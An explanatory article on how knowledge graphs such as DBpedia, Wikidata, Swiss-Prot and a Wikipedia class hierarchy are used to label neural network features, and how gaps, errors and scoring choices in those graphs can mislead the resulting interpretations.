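# How gaps and errors in knowledge graphs affect the interpretation of neural network features

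## How is a knowledge graph used to say what a neural network feature means?

A neural network turns an input, such as a text, a photograph or a protein sequence, into an output through successive layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not assign meanings to these numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what such systems can do and what people understand about how they do it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to close that gap by studying a network's internals.

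Researchers often still interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it strongly and guessing what they have in common. A knowledge graph, which is a store of facts that a program can query, can replace the guess with a search. If the biographies that activate a feature all concern socialist realist painters, and the graph records each painter's movement, a program can find the common property without anyone reading the biographies. However, the people and software that compiled the graph left out some facts and recorded others wrongly, and any description drawn from it inherits those faults.

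### Features, neurons and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a scalar (a single number) that a network computes and that may have a meaning. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, allow any scalar function of the input, including one neuron, a weighted sum of neurons (a "direction" in the space of activations), or a unit of an auxiliary network.

Individual neurons are usually hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The standard explanation comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks, and starts from the observation that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the counting argument that a network with more concepts than neurons cannot have a separate neuron for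 each concept. The concepts have to overlap, which does little harm as long as only a few of them are present in any one input.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to undo this overlap. It rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. If $x$ is the list of activations at some layer, the SAE approximates it as

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

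where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, and $f_i(x)$ is the amount of that direction present in this input. Training penalises both a poor reconstruction of $x$ and the use of many features at once, so most of the $f_i(x)$ are at or near zero for any given input. The numbers $f_i(x)$ are the features that then need a meaning.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, measured how much this helps. They trained SAEs on ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences, and expanded each layer of 320 neurons into 10,240 features. They then compared neurons and features with 433 known biological concepts. At most 46 neurons in a layer clearly matched a concept, and those covered 15 concepts. Up to 2,548 SAE features in a layer did so, covering up to 143 concepts. Part of the difference in matches comes from having more candidates, since the matches in the best layers make up about 14%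 of neurons and 25% of features. The larger number of candidates does not as easily explain the increase from 15 concepts to 143.

### Triples, classes and ontologies

*Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines a knowledge graph as a graph of data meant to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world, with entities as nodes and the relations between them as edges. Each edge can be written as a triple of entity, relation and value, such as (Santiago, capital of, Chile). Two large open examples are DBpedia, which software extracts from Wikipedia, and Wikidata, which volunteers build.

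Most graphs also have an ontology, which defines their classes and relations and how these relate to each other. It usually includes a class hierarchy, in which, for example, every capital is a city and every city is a place. From the triple about Santiago and the rule that every capital is a city, a program can derive that Santiago is a city even if nobody entered that fact. Both the definitions and the individual facts can have gaps. *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024) uses the conventional names for these two parts, the terminology box for the definitions and the assertion box for the facts.

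Hogan and colleagues explain that a graph represents incomplete information by omitting an edge, so a missing edge can mean either that the relation doesn't hold or that nobody recorded it.

Several of the references that interpretability researchers use are not strictly knowledge graphs. Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the UniProt protein database, attaches annotations such as "binding site" to stretches of a protein. Simon and Zou use it as a table of yes-or-no labels, one for each pairing of an amino acid with a concept. Image collections that list the objects in each picture are used in a similar way. "Reference graph" is a convenient name for any structured source used to interpret features, and missing entries cause the same problem in all of them.

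### From activations to a label

The methods differ in detail but follow the same basic steps. *Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability of Deep Learning Interpretations* (d'Aquin and Klochko, 2025) illustrates them with a small text classifier that predicts from a painter's biography whether a major museum exhibits the painter's work.

1. Run a set of inputs through the network, here the biographies.
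2. Record the feature's activation on every input and pick out the extremes. D'Aquin and Klochko kept the 20 biographies with the highest activation and the 20 with the lowest.
3. Link each input to its entry in the graph. The biographies came from DBpedia, so every one already had an identifier there.
4. Collect the properties of those entries (movement, nationality, period), including properties that lie two relations away.
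5. Score how well a property, or a combination of properties, separates the high inputs from the low ones.
6. Take the best-scoring description as the label.

For one feature, the description was mainly "socialist realism", narrowed by period and by a connection with Romania. Using this description to separate biographies with high activation from those with low activation gave the right answer for 37 out of 40 (92.5%).

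Linking was easy in this case because of where the texts came from. Photographs have no entry in any graph, so Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), who labelled 64 neurons of an image classifier in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, linked each picture through the objects in it. Human annotators had listed these objects (door, window, and so on), and the software linked each name to a class in a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia, but only if the two names matched exactly. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) replaces such whole-image object lists with measurements of small patches of the picture. Scoring methods also vary, with d'Aquin and Klochko fitting decision trees and Dalal and colleagues using concept induction, a search for a logical class description.

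### Scoring a match on ten inputs

This example uses an invented feature and ten short texts about places in South America. The graph records which places are capitals and which are cities. The last column gives the truth, which a researcher would not normally have.

| Text about | Feature active | Graph: capital | Graph: city | Capital in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago | yes | yes | yes | yes |
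| Lima | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Quito | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Montevideo | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Cusco | yes | – | yes | no |
| Bogotá | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Arica | no | – | yes | no |
| Valparaíso | no | – | yes | no |
| Lake Titicaca | no | – | – | no |
| Amazon River | no | – | – | no |

The inputs that activate the feature form the set $A$, and the inputs that the graph labels with the concept form the set $G$. For "capital", $A$ has five members, $G$ has four, and they share three.

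- Precision is the share of activating inputs that carry the label, $|A \cap G| / |A|$, or 3/5 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of labelled inputs on which the feature is active, $|A \cap G| / |G|$, or 3/4 = 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$, about 0.67.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is $|A \cap G| / |A \cup G|$, or 3/6 = 0.50.

The label "city" does better. All five activating texts are about cities, so its precision is 1.00. The feature is active on five of the eight cities, so its recall is 0.63, its F1 0.77 and its IoU 0.63. A program that picks the label with the highest score would call this a city feature. Adding just one triple, the one about Montevideo, would raise the F1 of "capital" to 0.80, and the program would pick that label instead.

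Precision alone is a bad guide, since "place" would also get a perfect 1.00. Oikarinen and colleagues make the point with a neuron that responds to pets: "animal" covers every activating image, and the neuron is active on every image of a "dog", yet both labels are wrong. F1 and IoU punish both mistakes, and they always rank candidate labels in the same order. (Anyone who goes to the original should know that Oikarinen and colleagues use the names precision and recall the other way round. F1 and IoU come out the same.)

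All four scores also need a cut-off above which a feature counts as active, because activations vary in strength. Simon and Zou tried five cut-offs for each feature-concept pair and kept the one with the highest F1.

### What a missing fact means

The dashes in the table can be read in two ways. The closed-world reading treats anything missing from the graph as false, so Montevideo is not a capital and counts as an error for the feature. The open-world reading treats anything missing as unknown, so Montevideo counts neither for nor against the feature. Hogan and colleagues give the example of a flight missing from a graph of transport links, which does not exist under the closed-world reading but might exist under the open-world one. They also describe a compromise, the local closed-world reading, which treats only certain parts of the graph as complete.

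The choice between a closed-world and an open-world reading matters because the ordinary scores are closed-world. They count facts missing from the graph as false, which gives "capital" a precision of 0.60. If missing facts count as unknown instead, the precision could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.00, depending on two facts that aren't in the graph.

Methods in use nearly always treat a missing fact as false, often in a minor step of data preparation. D'Aquin and Klochko discard any property that is missing for more than half of the inputs and set the remaining missing values to 0, which for a yes-or-no property is indistinguishable from a recorded "no". Dalal and colleagues count an image as lacking a class unless the annotations and the hierarchy together imply it. Simon and Zou count an active amino acid outside any annotated stretch as a false positive, though when they examined some of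 these by hand, they found that the error was a missing annotation.

### Why a match can be poor, and why a good one can mislead

Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than a fifth of the features that Simon and Zou extracted. D'Aquin and Klochko mention two possible reasons why a graph might describe a feature badly. The interpretability method may have failed, or the graph may be incomplete. It helps to divide these reasons further and to consider the model itself as another possible cause.

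- The model lacks the concept. Nothing in the network tracks capitals, the feature is active on an arbitrary mixture of texts, and no graph, however complete, would yield a clean label.
- The feature-finding method split the concept or blended it with others. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on some inputs because a more specific one has taken over its direction; a separate "Colombia" feature could explain why the toy feature is silent on Bogotá. Blending is the reverse case. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested hundreds of SAEs and found some whose features pass for single-meaning on the usual measures while still mixing concepts, with the features that contribute most to the total activation among the worst.
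- The graph has a vocabulary gap, meaning that it has no class or relation for the concept at all. Cusco was the capital of the Inca Empire. If the feature responds to seats of government past and present, Cusco is no error, but an ontology that defines only capitals of existing states offers nothing to match it with.
- The graph has an instance gap: the concept is there, but some true instances are not recorded, as with Montevideo.
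- The link from input to entry failed. A program might attach the text about Santiago to the entry for Santiago de Compostela in Spain. With the letter-for-letter matching that Dalal and colleagues use, a difference in spelling is enough to lose an object.

These causes produce much the same low score, and sometimes they are hard to separate even in principle. One of Simon and Zou's features is active on exactly two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, a family of protein regions. Its precision is perfect, but its recall is 0.011 because Swiss-Prot marks the whole domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. The feature may represent only a fragment of the domain concept, or it may represent a smaller concept that the database lacks. Simon and Zou instead changed the scoring to count a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere inside it, and recall rose to 1.0.

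The opposite error is a spurious match. Texts about capitals tend to mention governments, so a feature that responds only to the word "government" could score well on "capital", particularly if the graph records capitals but not which words a text contains. Something like this may have happened with a neuron that Dalal and colleagues labelled "cross_walk". They searched the web for images under that label, and 88.7% of them activated the neuron, which was enough to confirm the label under their rule. But 28.9% of the images retrieved for all the other labels also activated it, and they suspect that it was responding to other parts of a road scene.

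An accurate match can also reveal little about what the network learned. Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2, which destroys what it learned in training, and trained new SAEs on the shuffled network. None of the new features matched the more complex biological concepts, but hundreds matched individual types of amino acid. An SAE can recover the type of each amino acid even from a network that has learned nothing, because the type is already present in the input.

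## How do working methods derive a description from the graph?

D'Aquin and Klochko search the graph with decision trees, while Dalal and colleagues search it with logical reasoning. Both look for a description that fits the inputs on which a feature is strongly active but not those on which it is weakly active or inactive. The graph's gaps and errors affect the description at particular steps, often through data preparation choices that look harmless.

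### Decision trees built from graph properties

A decision tree is a branching series of simple tests that ends in a prediction. D'Aquin and Klochko fit a new tree for each feature, using a table with one row for each of the 20 high and 20 low inputs. The columns come from the graph, so if the graph records that a painter was born in Bucharest and that Bucharest is in Romania, the painter's row gets the value "Romania" in a column for the country of the birthplace. If the birthplace is missing from the graph, the row lacks both the city and everything the graph records about it.

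The rule that drops any column blank in more than half of the rows tends to remove properties that only some things can have, such as the ruler whom a court painter served. Suppose a feature picks out court painters perfectly. All 20 high rows should name a ruler and all 20 low rows should be blank, so the column is exactly half blank and is kept. If the graph lacks the ruler for just one of those painters, the rule drops the column, and the tree can no longer use the property that explains the feature.

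Filling the remaining blanks with 0 is a problem in numerical columns, where 0 is an ordinary value. A tree can then separate painters by whether anyone recorded their birth year. When an input has several values for one numerical property, the program averages them. For example, a compound of two elements gets the mean of their electronegativities. If the graph has only one of the two values, the program uses it for the whole compound, and the table doesn't show that the other is missing.

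Finally the software fits the tree, with a limit on its depth, meaning the number of tests it may apply in a row. The share of the 40 rows that the tree sorts correctly is the feature's interpretability score. (D'Aquin and Klochko call this score "accuracy" in some places and "precision" in others. It is accuracy, and it differs from the precision defined earlier.)

The "socialist realism" description of the painter feature, which scored 92.5%, came from a tree of depth three. Another tree of that depth, for a feature in a later layer, mainly separates Italian men from Spanish painters, with further tests on religion, region and period. It sorts 38 of the 40 biographies correctly (95%). D'Aquin and Klochko present both trees as illustrations and note that the model is simple and that both the data and DBpedia are noisy.

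Their main study concerns MEGNet, a network that predicts a material's formation energy from its atomic structure. Formation energy is the change in energy when a material forms from its elements. They ran nearly 70,000 materials through the network. They used a purpose-built graph as the reference, which combines a public materials database with a library of data on the chemical elements. Every material already had an identifier in the database, so linking the materials to the graph was again easy.

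They compared three kinds of candidate feature: individual neurons, which were the baseline, the units of an SAE with three times as many units as the layer has neurons, and the units of a self-organizing map. The map is a grid of 25 reference vectors that training adjusts until each resembles a group of similar activation patterns. A map unit's value is the distance between its reference vector and an input's activations. The two painter features also came from such maps.

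The table gives the average accuracy of the 16 best trees for each layer and method, with trees limited to a single test. The layers run from early to late.

| MEGNet layer | Neurons | Self-organizing map | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 0, activation | 0.743 | 0.815 | 0.780 |
| Block 1, node function | 0.743 | 0.847 | 0.795 |
| Block 1, state function | 0.814 | 0.868 | 0.820 |
| Block 2, node function | 0.743 | 0.858 | 0.796 |
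| Block 2, state function | 0.809 | 0.855 | 0.835 |
| Output, first tested layer | 0.778 | 0.863 | 0.814 |
| Output, second tested layer | 0.744 | 0.779 | 0.788 |

Neurons rank last in every layer, but averaging the best 16 units favours methods with more units to choose from. In the smallest layer, the neuron average includes all 16 neurons, while the map's average covers the best 16 of 25 units and the SAE's covers the best 16 of 48.

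Some of the tests make physical sense. Several trees test the number of elements or atoms in the material. Many use electron affinity, the energy change when an atom gains an electron, which d'Aquin and Klochko relate to the predicted formation energy. Some of the most common tests are odder, such as those that use an element's abundance in the Earth's crust or the uncertainty of its atomic weight. These properties may be proxies for which elements are present, or the tests may have been selected by chance.

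### How well can a tree fit 40 inputs by chance?

D'Aquin and Klochko fit each tree to its 40 inputs and score it by its accuracy on the same 40. They don't mention testing it on inputs kept out of the fitting. When a program tries many properties on so few inputs, one may fit well by chance.

A short calculation shows the size of the problem. Take a numerical property that has nothing to do with the feature and sort the 40 inputs by its value. The 20 high and 20 low inputs then appear in random order, and the tree may cut the list anywhere. Counting the possible orders gives the probability that the best cut sorts at least 30 inputs correctly:

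$$2\binom{40}{10}\Big/\binom{40}{20} \approx 0.012$$

A single irrelevant property reaches 75% accuracy about once in 80 tries. With 100 such properties that vary independently, the chance that at least one reaches 75% is about 71%. The best of the 100 averages about 75%, and the best of 20 averages about 72%. The right baseline for a one-test tree is therefore in the low or middle seventies, not the 50% expected from guessing.

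Neurons average 0.743 or 0.744 in four of the seven MEGNet layers, which is no better than this. D'Aquin and Klochko say that neurons are interpretable to an extent, at least more than random, but these figures cannot establish that. The self-organizing maps average about 85% or more in five layers, an accuracy that fewer than one search in 100 would reach even with 100 irrelevant properties to choose from. The SAE figures fall between those for neurons and maps. The calculation is only a rough guide, because real properties overlap (several of the graph's columns are different measures of atomic radius) and tree software uses a slightly different rule to choose its cuts.

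Deeper trees fit by chance more easily because each further test works on a smaller group. If a branch has eight biographies left, four high and four low, a yes-or-no property assigned by coin flips has a 1 in 128 chance of separating them perfectly. With 100 such properties, the chance that at least one does so is more than half. So the first test in the painter tree, on socialist realism, is more trustworthy than the later ones on Romania or the nineteenth century, which may rest on a handful of people.

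D'Aquin and Klochko suggest that the features their method describes badly could be its most valuable output, because a feature that the graph cannot describe may show where to add knowledge. They do not investigate any of these features to find out whether the graph or the interpretability method was at fault. Chance fits also complicate the idea, because a graph that lacks the right property will often supply a wrong one that scores well enough to hide the gap.

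### Concept induction and the ECII program

Dalal and colleagues use concept induction, which comes from research on ontologies. The program receives a set $P$ of positive examples, a set $N$ of negative examples and a body of background knowledge $K$. It looks for a class description $E$, such as "contains a footboard and a chain", that meets two conditions:

$$K \models E(p) \text{ for every } p \in P, \qquad K \not\models E(n) \text{ for every } n \in N$$

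The symbol $\models$ means "logically implies". A perfect description rarely exists, so the program ranks imperfect ones by the share of examples they classify correctly.

For a positive image, the background knowledge has to imply that the description applies, but for a negative image it only has to fail to imply this, which is the closed-world reading. Missing annotations can therefore make a label look worse or better than it is. If annotators overlooked the crosswalk in a positive street scene, the omission counts against the label "crosswalk". In a negative scene, the same omission counts in the label's favour, even though the neuron did not respond to a crosswalk that was there.

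The established program for the task, DL-Learner, calls a logical reasoner for every candidate description. A single run could take over two hours, and labelling neurons takes many runs. In *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics*, Sarker and Hitzler (2018) replaced it with ECII, which calls the reasoner once, stores which classes each object belongs to, and scores candidates by comparing sets. On the smallest of their image problems, ECII took 2 seconds and DL-Learner took 577. On a larger one, they stopped DL-Learner after 75 minutes, when it had found only a trivial description. ECII took 51 seconds to find descriptions with an average accuracy of 0.94.

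ECII is faster, but its descriptions were worse on that smallest problem. They averaged 0.74 under ECII's own scoring but only 0.42 under a full reasoner, well below DL-Learner's 0.93. Part of the difference probably comes from negation. ECII counts an object as "not a vehicle" if nothing in the stored data makes it a vehicle, whereas a full reasoner does so only if it can prove that the object is not one.

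By default, ECII also discards every class that occurs among both the positive and the negative examples, so one false annotation in a negative image is enough to remove the correct class from the search. When Sarker and Hitzler switched this default off for the same small problem, the average score by ECII's own measure rose from 0.74 to 1.00, and the running time from 2 to 24 seconds.

### How the Wikipedia class hierarchy was cleaned

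For *Wikipedia Knowledge Graph for Explainable AI* (2020), Sarker, Schwartz and colleagues built the class hierarchy from a download of the English Wikipedia. They turned each article into an individual, each category into a class, and each subcategory into a subclass.

Wikipedia's editors do not design categories as a logical hierarchy, so the links between them sometimes form loops. The data listed "1949 establishments in India" as a subcategory of "1949 establishments in Asia" and also the reverse. Read as logic, these two links make the categories identical. To break the loops, Sarker and colleagues started at Wikipedia's top category and worked down level by level, dropping any link that led back to a category above. This method keeps or drops links based on their distance from the top, without checking whether they are true.

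| | Before | After | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 1,901,708 | 1,860,342 | 2.2% |
| Individuals | 6,145,050 | 6,079,748 | 1.1% |
| Links from class to parent class | 5,962,463 | 3,973,845 | 33% |
| Links from individual to class | 57,335,031 | 27,991,282 | 51% |

The percentages here are calculated from the published counts, since those printed in the original are about a hundred times too small. The loss of half the links from articles to categories is strange, because an article has no subcategories and so cannot be part of a cycle. It may be a side effect of how the program went through the data. The loss of a third of the links between classes matters more for neuron labelling, because Dalal and colleagues use only the class hierarchy and attach their own images to it.

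Sarker and colleagues nevertheless report minimal information loss. They compared the Wikipedia version with two other graphs, SUMO and the DBpedia schema, on the 22 classes whose names match exactly in all three, and judged the parent classes to be similar in meaning, with minor differences. This is a weak test because classes with the same name can mean different things. The listed parents of "Sound" are "body of water" in SUMO, "document" and "work" in DBpedia, and "consciousness" and "mind" in the Wikipedia version, so the name refers to a stretch of sea in the first, a recording in the second and a sensation in the third.

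False links also remained after the cleaning. "German inventors" has "Science and technology in Germany" among its parents, so a reasoner would infer that every German inventor is an instance of "Science and technology in Germany". Sarker and colleagues acknowledge that this is odd and attribute it to Wikipedia's messiness.

### From neurons to label hypotheses

The annotated photographs come from the ADE20K collection. In *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) made a first attempt with 29 frequently active neurons. They tried three definitions of "active" and got long lists of household words for a neuron, such as arm, back, cabinet, ceiling and chair.

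*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) uses a stricter design. It examines the 64 neurons in the layer just before the output of a network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene. For each neuron, the positive images were those that brought it to at least 80% of its maximum activation, and the negative images were those that left it at 20% or below. Fourteen neurons did not activate on any of the 1,370 test images, and ECII produced a label for each of the other 50.

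All 50 labels scored above 0.96, but the score means very little when negative images far outnumber positive ones. With 15 positive and 1,000 negative images, a label that applied to no image would score 1,000/1,015, or 0.985. In a similar case, Sarker and colleagues tested their hierarchy by having ECII describe what distinguished four workroom photographs from 55 warehouse photographs. The descriptions averaged 0.93, which is also what a description that fit none of the photographs would score.

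Small differences between such scores decide the label. For the neuron labelled "cross_walk", that label scored 0.994 and the third-ranked candidate, "bushes, bush", scored 0.993. With at most 1,370 images, that gap amounts to one or two photographs, so a couple of missing or mistaken annotations could have changed the label. Dalal and colleagues say that the hierarchy and its links to the images are imperfect and that better-curated knowledge should improve the results.

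### Testing the labels on new images

Because the scores did not separate good labels from bad ones, Dalal and colleagues tested each label with the same web-search test they used for "cross_walk". A label passes if at least 80% of the pictures found under it activate the neuron. Twenty of the 50 labels passed, counting "skyscraper" twice because two neurons have that label. The two right-hand columns give the share of pictures that activated the neuron.

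| Label | ECII score | Pictures found under the label | Pictures found under other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| mountain, bushes | 0.995 | 87.0% | 25.0% |
| building | 0.997 | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| central_reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| dishcloth, toaster | 0.999 | 16.0% | 39.1% |
| paper_towels, jar | 0.999 | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The first three labels passed. The last two failed completely, despite having the highest ECII scores of the five.

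The 80% rule sets a minimum for recall but not for precision, using the search engine's results in place of the graph's labels. The neuron labelled "central_reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a motorway) also activates on 85% of the pictures found under other labels, so almost any label would have passed. The pictures also add some noise. In the first version of the study, a search for "edifice" returned a model of wristwatch.

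Dalal and colleagues also report inconsistent figures for what counts as activating a neuron. They kept a fifth of the pictures for a statistical check, and state that 43 of the 47 crosswalk pictures in this set brought the neuron to at least 8.72, which is 80% of its maximum. But they give the median activation of those 47 pictures as 4.13, which is impossible if nine tenths of the values are at least 8.72. The published figures fit a cut-off at zero much better, because the median is zero in every case where fewer than half the pictures "activate" a neuron. If the cut-off was zero, ECII derived the labels from images that activated a neuron strongly, but a new picture counted as confirming a label if it activated the neuron at all.

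The statistical check compares the ranks of activations on the label's own pictures with those on all the others. All of the 20 confirmed labels except "building" passed. This is good evidence that the neurons respond more to pictures found under their labels than to a mixture of pictures of toasters, roads and bathrooms, but much weaker evidence that the label is the best description.

### A comparison with two other labelling methods

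In their 2024 paper, Dalal and colleagues relabelled the same neurons with two methods that do not use the Wikipedia hierarchy. The first, CLIP-Dissect, needs no annotations. It uses CLIP, a model trained to relate pictures to text, to choose labels from 20,000 common English words. For the second, they gave the language model GPT-4 the names of the annotated objects in the positive and negative images, and it proposed what distinguished the positive images.

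| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Different labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction did best because it yielded the most distinct labels. GPT-4 produced confirmed labels for more neurons, but these were mostly broad, such as "kitchen" and "street scene", and close to the ten categories the network had learned to output. The better method depends on whether the goal is variety or a label for as many neurons as possible.

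For 11 of the 30 neurons on which the concept-induction label failed, GPT-4's label passed. The neuron labelled "dishcloth, toaster" activated on 87% of pictures found under "kitchen", and one labelled "sideboard", with a pass rate of 21%, activated on 95% of pictures of dining rooms. Dalal and colleagues had not linked scene types to the hierarchy, so ECII had no record that any photograph showed a kitchen or a dining room. GPT-4 also worked from object names, but it could infer the room from them.

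That explanation would be better supported if the confirmation rule were stricter. The three methods labelled one neuron "slope", "dining" and "outdoor scenery", and all three labels passed both the rule and the statistical check. Another neuron passed the rule as both "bathroom" and "living room".

Dalal and colleagues also tested whether a simple classifier could detect each concept from the activations of all 64 neurons together. For "toaster", it was right on 97% of test pictures. The layer therefore carries information that distinguishes pictures of toasters from others, although the neuron that ECII labeled "toaster" does not respond to them reliably. The low pass rate in this case mostly reflects the attempt to assign the concept to a single neuron, and is little evidence about whether the network represents toasters.

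## What is missing or wrong in knowledge graphs, and how is it measured?

The descriptions of painters, materials and street scenes all depended on recorded facts. Such records have several kinds of defects, and no single check finds them all. For example, comparing recorded facts with the world can identify false facts, but not missing ones.

### The main defects, with examples

- An entity can be missing. According to *UniProt* (2018), a description of the protein database by its maintainers, the database held over 120 million proteins, and expert curators had annotated just over half a million of them. The rest had no entry in Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part.
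- A fact can be missing from an entry that exists. The Gene Ontology (GO) is a standard vocabulary for what genes do, together with a database that applies it to particular genes. It describes a gene's product by its molecular function, its location in the cell and the biological process it contributes to. Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, report that only 47% of human protein-coding genes have a reviewed annotation for all three.
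- A class or relation can be missing. GO had terms such as "methylated histone binding" for proteins that attach to histones, which package DNA. These terms didn't capture what the attachment was for. The editors added separate terms for proteins that write, read or erase chemical marks on histones, and reviewed more than 2,000 annotations by hand.
- A fact can be false. Wikidata attributed the sculpture "L'Homme qui marche I" to the foundry Susse Frères instead of to Alberto Giacometti. This example comes from an audit in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a study that uses obscure facts to estimate the size of language models.
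- A fact can be outdated. The same audit found the company Roku still listed in Los Gatos, although it had moved to San Jose in 2019.
- The class hierarchy can be wrong. GO listed "histone H2A acetylation" as a biological process until its editors withdrew the term on the grounds that it describes a molecular function. Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, confirm classification errors and overly general subclass links in parts of Wikidata.
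- Entities can be duplicated or confused. *SQuIREL* (2026) mentions duplicate entries as a recognised sign of low quality in Wikidata. Confusion is the reverse, with one entry mixing facts about two things. Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, print a sample list of five triples about "Michael Jordan". Four fit the basketball player, including a role in *Space Jam*, but the birthplace, "LA", belongs to a computer scientist of the same name.

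Some disputed entries don't fit any of these categories. Wikidata gives a single answer for each of Cape Plaka in Crimea and Loaita Cay in the Spratly Islands, although their political status is contested. A checker who disagrees with one of these answers has not necessarily found an error.

### How accurate are the recorded facts?

The accuracy of a graph is the share of its triples that are true. Nobody can check millions of triples by hand, so researchers check a random sample and calculate how far its accuracy may lie from that of the whole graph. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ sampled triples is correct, the usual 95% confidence interval is

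$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The part after the ± sign is the margin of error. Setting it to a chosen value $\varepsilon$ and solving for $n$ gives the sample size:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, \hat p(1-\hat p)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Suppose a researcher expects about 88% of the triples to be correct and wants a margin of five percentage points. The formula gives $3.84 \times 0.88 \times 0.12 / 0.0025 \approx 162.3$, so 163 triples are enough. A researcher who can't estimate the accuracy should assume the worst case, 50%, which requires 385 triples. Halving the margin quadruples the number of triples to check. The size of the graph does not appear in the formula, so a large graph needs hardly more checking than a small one.

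Gao and colleagues tried this on a graph of 2.65 million triples about films and television, built from IMDb and Wikidata. They drew triples in small batches and stopped once the margin of error fell below five points. They checked 174 triples in 3.53 hours and estimated the graph's accuracy at 88%, with a margin of 4.85 points.

Annotators took an average of 45 seconds to work out which person or film a triple was about, and another 25 to check the fact itself. Gao and colleagues therefore also tried a two-stage design. They picked entities at random, with a probability proportional to the number of triples each one has, and annotators then checked a limited number of triples about each. The weighting keeps the estimate unbiased. Annotators checked 178 triples about only 24 entities in 1.4 hours. This gave an estimate of 90%, with a margin of 4.97 points, which is consistent with the first.

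The usual confidence interval becomes unreliable when nearly every triple is correct. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2024) illustrates this with selected runs from tests on a graph whose true accuracy is 90%. In one run, the first 30 triples were all correct, so the formula gave a margin of error of zero, and the procedure stopped and reported perfect accuracy. Another run stopped after 55 triples with an estimate of 96.4% and an interval that excluded the true value and extended past 100%.

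They recommend the Wilson interval, which with $z = 1.96$ is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If all 30 triples in a sample of 30 are correct, the confidence interval runs from 88.7% to 100%. Half its width is 5.7 points, so a researcher who wanted a margin of five points would keep checking triples. *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2025) replaces confidence intervals with Bayesian credible intervals, which contain the true accuracy with a stated probability.

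All these intervals account only for chance in drawing the sample, not for annotators' mistakes or different definitions of what counts as correct. Gao and colleagues asked annotators to confirm each fact in several sources where possible. In *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (2026), annotators marked a triple as valid if it made some kind of sense, however inaccurate it was. The share of triples that are valid by that definition could be far higher than the share that are accurate.

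Using language models instead of human checkers can badly bias estimates of a knowledge graph's accuracy. *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, 2026) tested four open models from 2024 and early 2025, without access to outside sources. On a DBpedia sample in which people had judged 85% of the triples correct, DeepSeek-V3 accepted only 52% of the correct triples and rejected 82% of the incorrect ones, so it would estimate the accuracy at about 47%. *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations* (Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso, 2024), which also used DBpedia, found that language models tended to overestimate accuracy. Since the bias can go either way, there is no simple correction for it. Newer models that can look facts up may do better, but they would need the same comparison with human judgements.

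The 2026 study instead uses the models to group entities that are likely to have similar accuracy, and people then check a sample from each group. This took 11% to 54% less effort than the alternatives, and the final estimate does not depend on the models being right.

### Why an accuracy figure misses some errors

An average error rate can hide large differences between relations. In the Wikidata audit, every river mouth that was checked against the web was right, while "named after" entries were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, with some self-referential errors. The audit covered 557 questions about obscure facts, chosen to test language models, so its error rate would not apply to Wikidata as a whole.

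Accuracy studies may also leave out the class hierarchy. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello count only individual facts (the assertion box), so a false subclass link does not lower their accuracy figures. Researchers could sample subclass links and check them by hand in the same way, but a plain percentage would count a false link near the top of the hierarchy as one error, even though it can affect thousands of classes below it.

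Software can find some entities that have been assigned to the wrong class. If the ontology states that nothing can be both a person and a place, any entity recorded as both must have at least one wrong class. *Typing Errors in Factual Knowledge Graphs* (2021) points out that counting these conflicts gives only a minimum number of errors, because a wrong class may be compatible with the entity's other classes. For example, the check would miss a novelist wrongly recorded as a footballer, since a footballer is also a person. The paper also quotes researchers who described DBpedia as free of duplication and "tainting issues", and reports findings that contradict this description.

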